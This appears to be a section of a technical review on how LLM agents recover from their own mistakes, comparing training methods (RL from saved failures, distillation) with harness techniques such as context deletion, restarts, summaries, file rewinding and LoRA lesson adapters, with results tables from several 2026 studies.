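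*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the method to safety. During training, a monitor saves the openings of the model's own unsafe reasoning. Later attempts start from these openings, and the model earns a reward for returning to a safe answer. The system uses ordinary prompts only when it has no saved openings left. It doesn't save failures from attempts that started from a saved opening, to keep errors from building on one another.

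For agents, the starting point must include the environment as well as the text. Xie and colleagues came closest to testing this idea on agent work when they ran RL from saved failures. Their method solved six more tasks than ordinary RL, but that difference is too small to show how much of Kim and colleagues' result carries over to tasks where mistakes damage files.

### What carries over from the imitation methods

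RL already has the state coverage that DAgger was designed to provide, but it lacks DAgger's corrective labels. Those labels are most useful when every attempt at a task fails, because a teacher's continuation then supplies the missing success. *When Every Rollout Fails* used proposals from a second model in this way. As with DAgger, this requires a teacher that can still succeed from the student's state.

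On-policy distillation combines easily with RL because both use the student's states and actions and differ only in the weight. A developer can blend the two:

$$w(s,a) = (1-c)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} + c\,A(s,a),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $c$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the teacher's scores give the student a signal at every token, even when all its attempts fail. Those scores stop helping once the student is about as good as the teacher, and from then on the reward can take it further. The blend also reduces the harm from a teacher that follows the student's mistakes, since a run that ends in failure gets a negative advantage however plausible the teacher found it.

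The useful part of scheduled sampling is the gradual handover from teacher to student. Guided-OPD, for example, did better when the teacher's share of turns declined than when it stayed fixed. An RL developer could apply the same idea by starting attempts near the end of a successful run and moving the starting point back as the student improves. The developer should not use the scheduled-sampling loss, however, because it trains the model to continue as if it had made no mistake. A reward for the final result gives credit to any continuation that succeeds.

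Recovery trajectories can prepare a model for RL, which can't reinforce a repair that the agent never makes. Hu and colleagues' desktop agent recovered from 0.35% of failed states before fine-tuning on recoveries and from 10.3% afterwards. If those rates applied equally to every state, the chance of at least one recovery in a group of 16 attempts would rise from 5.5% to 82%. Some states are much harder than others, so the actual improvement would be smaller. RL can then start from points in the same failed runs, where the agent can find its own repairs instead of copying the recorded ones.

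## Can the errors be hidden instead?

Hiding errors from the model can work when they do harm only because the model sees them. A harness can delete old turns, clean up the text or start a new session without training the model. But an edit to the wrong file stays in the repository even if the record of it is deleted, and an agent that can't see a failed attempt may repeat it.

### Deleting old turns

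The simplest method is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. When Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running-sum task, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. Each turn of that task needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word, so the older turns added nothing except their errors. Most agent tasks do depend on older turns. At turn 60, a coding agent may need a condition the user set at turn 1 or an error message from turn 20. A window also can't correct a total that is already wrong, because the model no longer has the earlier words it would need to redo the sum.

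Sinha and colleagues also tried the opposite, telling models at every turn to check their last total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns. But checking used so many tokens that these models filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models, which earlier errors hadn't harmed on this task, hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

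A harness can also delete the model's earlier reasoning and keep its answers. When Sinha and colleagues did this to models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to, the models stopped reasoning, perhaps because they were imitating a transcript that contained only answers. The RL-trained Qwen3 thinking models kept reasoning.

### Cleaning up a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to clean up a wrong draft before a model answers the same problem. In one, the model revises the draft. In the other, the model first outlines a strategy without using the draft, then keeps only the draft's correct and useful steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models on tests that include CRUXEval, which measures reasoning about code. None of these prompts told the model to check the draft before answering.

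| Model | Benchmark | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | CRUXEval | 61.3 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 49.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | GPQA | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Nemotron-32B | HMMT 2025 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | CRUXEval | 77.1 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 73.8 |

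Both methods helped in every row, but neither reliably restored accuracy to the no-draft level. Cheng and colleagues suggest that revision works less well because the model still reads the incorrect draft while revising. Filtering raised Nemotron-32B well above its no-draft score on HMMT 2025, so some of the benefit there must come from the extra thinking or good steps in the draft.

These methods at least double the compute needed for an answer. If the developer knows that the draft is wrong, deleting it gives the same score as having no draft and takes no extra compute. Cleaning up the draft makes sense mainly when it may be right or contains work worth keeping, which is usually the case for an agent halfway through a task.

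### Starting again in a fresh session

In *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), Yang argues that agents should always clear the context before retrying. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds in a clean context, and $p_1$ the chance when a failed attempt is still visible. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

if the failures stay in the context, and $1-(1-p_0)^K$ if each attempt starts clean. Clean restarts are better whenever $p_1$ is lower than $p_0$, but Yang assumes that it is.

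The evidence for this assumption is one company's results for a coding agent, which fixed 76.1% of bugs at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Fitting the first formula to these results gives a $p_1$ of only 11%, and the second formula predicts that clean restarts would have fixed 98.6%. But differences in difficulty between bugs could produce the same figures even if the context did no harm. Suppose the agent always fixes 69.3% of the bugs, never fixes 17.1%, and fixes the remaining 13.6% half the time. It would then fix 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three, even if every attempt started clean. Yang acknowledges that the model leaves out difficulty. Another agent in the same paper solved 33.2% of tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts, while the formula for clean restarts predicts 86.7%.

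A restart can also bring back the mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that called software tools. When the context contained a failed call and its error message, the models became more likely to repeat that call. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of the content of the error message.

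Deleting a failed call and retrying made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as leaving it in, and the models didn't complete more tasks. The models always chose the most probable token, so the same context produced the same call. Random sampling would weaken this effect, but an agent that confused two similar file names once may well confuse them again. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong keeps the information about the failure without giving the model text to copy, and it removed 76% of the rise in the log-probability of repeating the call. The effect was weaker in the larger models, so its size in current agents is unknown.

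### Replacing the history with a summary

The summaries that agents already use on long tasks can leave out errors, but the model writing them has to predict what the agent will need later. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that rewriting the history can also change which conclusions seem settled. In the discount example, "the leftover file probably holds the discount logic" could become "discount logic: leftover file", which drops the "probably" that might have made the agent check.

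*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found many unsupported statements of this kind. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the environment's output and 3 others contradicted it. The researchers traced only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often an unsupported entry leads to failure. Their remedy is to check each entry against the original outputs before the agent sees it.

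Omissions cause different problems. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), failed runs were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work if the summary had left out something critical. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that rewrote their working memory at every step. Rewriting kept prompts short but multiplied costs by 1.2 to 1.8. On one benchmark, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more calls, while none did without rewriting. When models treated a result as unreliable, they kept checking it, although the value was usually still in memory.

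### When the mistake is still in the files

If the harness deletes turns 5 and 6 from the discount agent's context, the agent finds a changed file and a passing test with no record of who made them or why. It may reasonably conclude that the discount code is finished. The deleted turns were misleading, but they were also the best evidence of what the agent needed to undo.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested a similar situation. They paused 319 runs in which an agent filling in a plan, such as a weekly schedule, had stored a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued the runs with the wrong value still stored but different versions of the record. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries that were correct at the end.

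| Record given to the new agent | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| The real mistake | 50.1% |
| The real mistake, plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| The real mistake, plus a note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| The correct value, as if the agent had already stored it | 43.7% |

The last record contains the right answer, but the agents did worse with it than with the real mistake. One explanation is that they treated the entry as finished. That can't fully explain the loss, because most of it came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain that part. The gain from the note overstates what a harness could achieve, since a harness often won't know the correct value. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect.

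A second experiment varied both the record and the environment, as the four-way test of the discount agent would. After an agent working with simulated apps changed a database, the researchers either kept or undid the change, and made the record show either success or failure. The table shows the percentage of tasks the same two models then completed.

| Record | Change missing | Change present |
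|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The agents did better when the record was true. A false report of failure also led to duplicated work. When the change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure report and in 4% after a true success report. The failure message included a statement that no data had changed, which may have made it especially persuasive.

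### Rewinding the files as well

A harness that saves the files at each step can undo the damage and hide the mistake together. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent return both its context and its files to an earlier point while keeping a note about what had gone wrong. They tested the method with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, then removed one part at a time.

| Method | Tasks completed |
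|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind files and context, keep a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind only the context, keep a note | 43.9% |
| Rewind only the files, keep a note | 65.9% |
| Rewind files and context, keep no note | 51.2% |

The agent solved 15 fewer tasks when its failed attempt was hidden but the effects stayed in the files than when it simply carried on. With the files restored, it solved 18 more tasks when the attempt was hidden than when it stayed in the context. This is good evidence that a failed attempt in the context can hurt a capable agent, but self-conditioning may not be the cause. When only the files are restored, the context describes work that no longer exists, and Pakhomov and colleagues' results suggest that this mismatch is harmful by itself.

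The note mattered even more. Without it, the agent completed 30 fewer tasks, presumably because it often made the same mistake again.

One task shows how carrying on, restarting and rewinding differ. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files, including six that were deliberately corrupt and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the corrupt files with valid ones. When the agent carried on, it made new corrupt files that didn't match the originals. Restarting brought back the originals but discarded the repairs, and all 26 new attempts failed. When the agent rewound to just before it ran the program, it kept the repairs and a note about the wrong mode, and finished the task.

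Restarting from the beginning with notes also did badly on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.4 completed 70.8% of tasks that way, 78.7% when it carried on, and 83.1% when it rewound. The gap between rewinding and carrying on is four tasks, which could be due to chance.

### Keeping the lesson in the weights

A note helps only while it is in the context. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Direction, which removes the failed attempt from the context but stores its lesson in a small set of added weights. After a failure, the agent reviews its run and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. Training on these produces a LoRA adapter of about 85 megabytes in roughly a minute and a half. The agent retries the task with the adapter and saves it in a library. If the agent later fails a task with a similar description, the software loads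 that adapter for the retry.

To test whether the lessons last, the researchers returned to 185 tasks that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 agent had failed. The agent faced each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time. It solved 18.9% of the tasks on all three occasions with Self-Direction, compared with 9.7% with plain retrying.

| Benchmark | Failed tasks | Solved all three times: retrying | Solved all three times: Self-Direction |
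|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 101 | 7 | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44 | 6 | 7 |
| Claw-Eval (office tools) | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 185 | 18 | 35 |

The total gain is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but 13 of the 17 extra tasks are research questions. On command-line work, which is closest to the discount example, the gain was one task. Most of the effect was on consistency. On the first return, the agent solved 52 tasks with Self-Direction and 42 with retrying. It solved 67% of those 52 on all three returns, compared with 43% of the 42.

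Some lessons carried over to new tasks. Adapters trained on easy GAIA questions raised success on harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second attempt without an adapter would have given 43%. Self-Direction trains the agent on its own errors, but it teaches the agent to avoid a mistake on the next attempt and doesn't test whether the agent can repair the damage from the previous attempt. It also needs a user or an automatic check to report the failure.

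### What hiding can and can't address

Hiding errors works best against self-conditioning and the effects of length, provided the agent can do the next step without the deleted text. It doesn't reduce a constant error rate. Fresh attempts give the agent more chances, but someone still has to identify the one that succeeded.

Undoing damage to an agent's environment requires either a saved copy or an agent that can make repairs. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't take back an email or a request to another company's server, so an agent that has charged a customer twice has to find the extra charge and refund it.

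Even when a saved copy exists, the harness can restore it only after someone notices the mistake. In Zhuang and colleagues' main experiments, an automatic check identified the first unmet requirement after every submission. But the discount agent's only test passes, so nothing would prompt a rewind at turn 7 unless the agent doubted its own test. Doubting it is part of the skill that recovery training is meant to teach.
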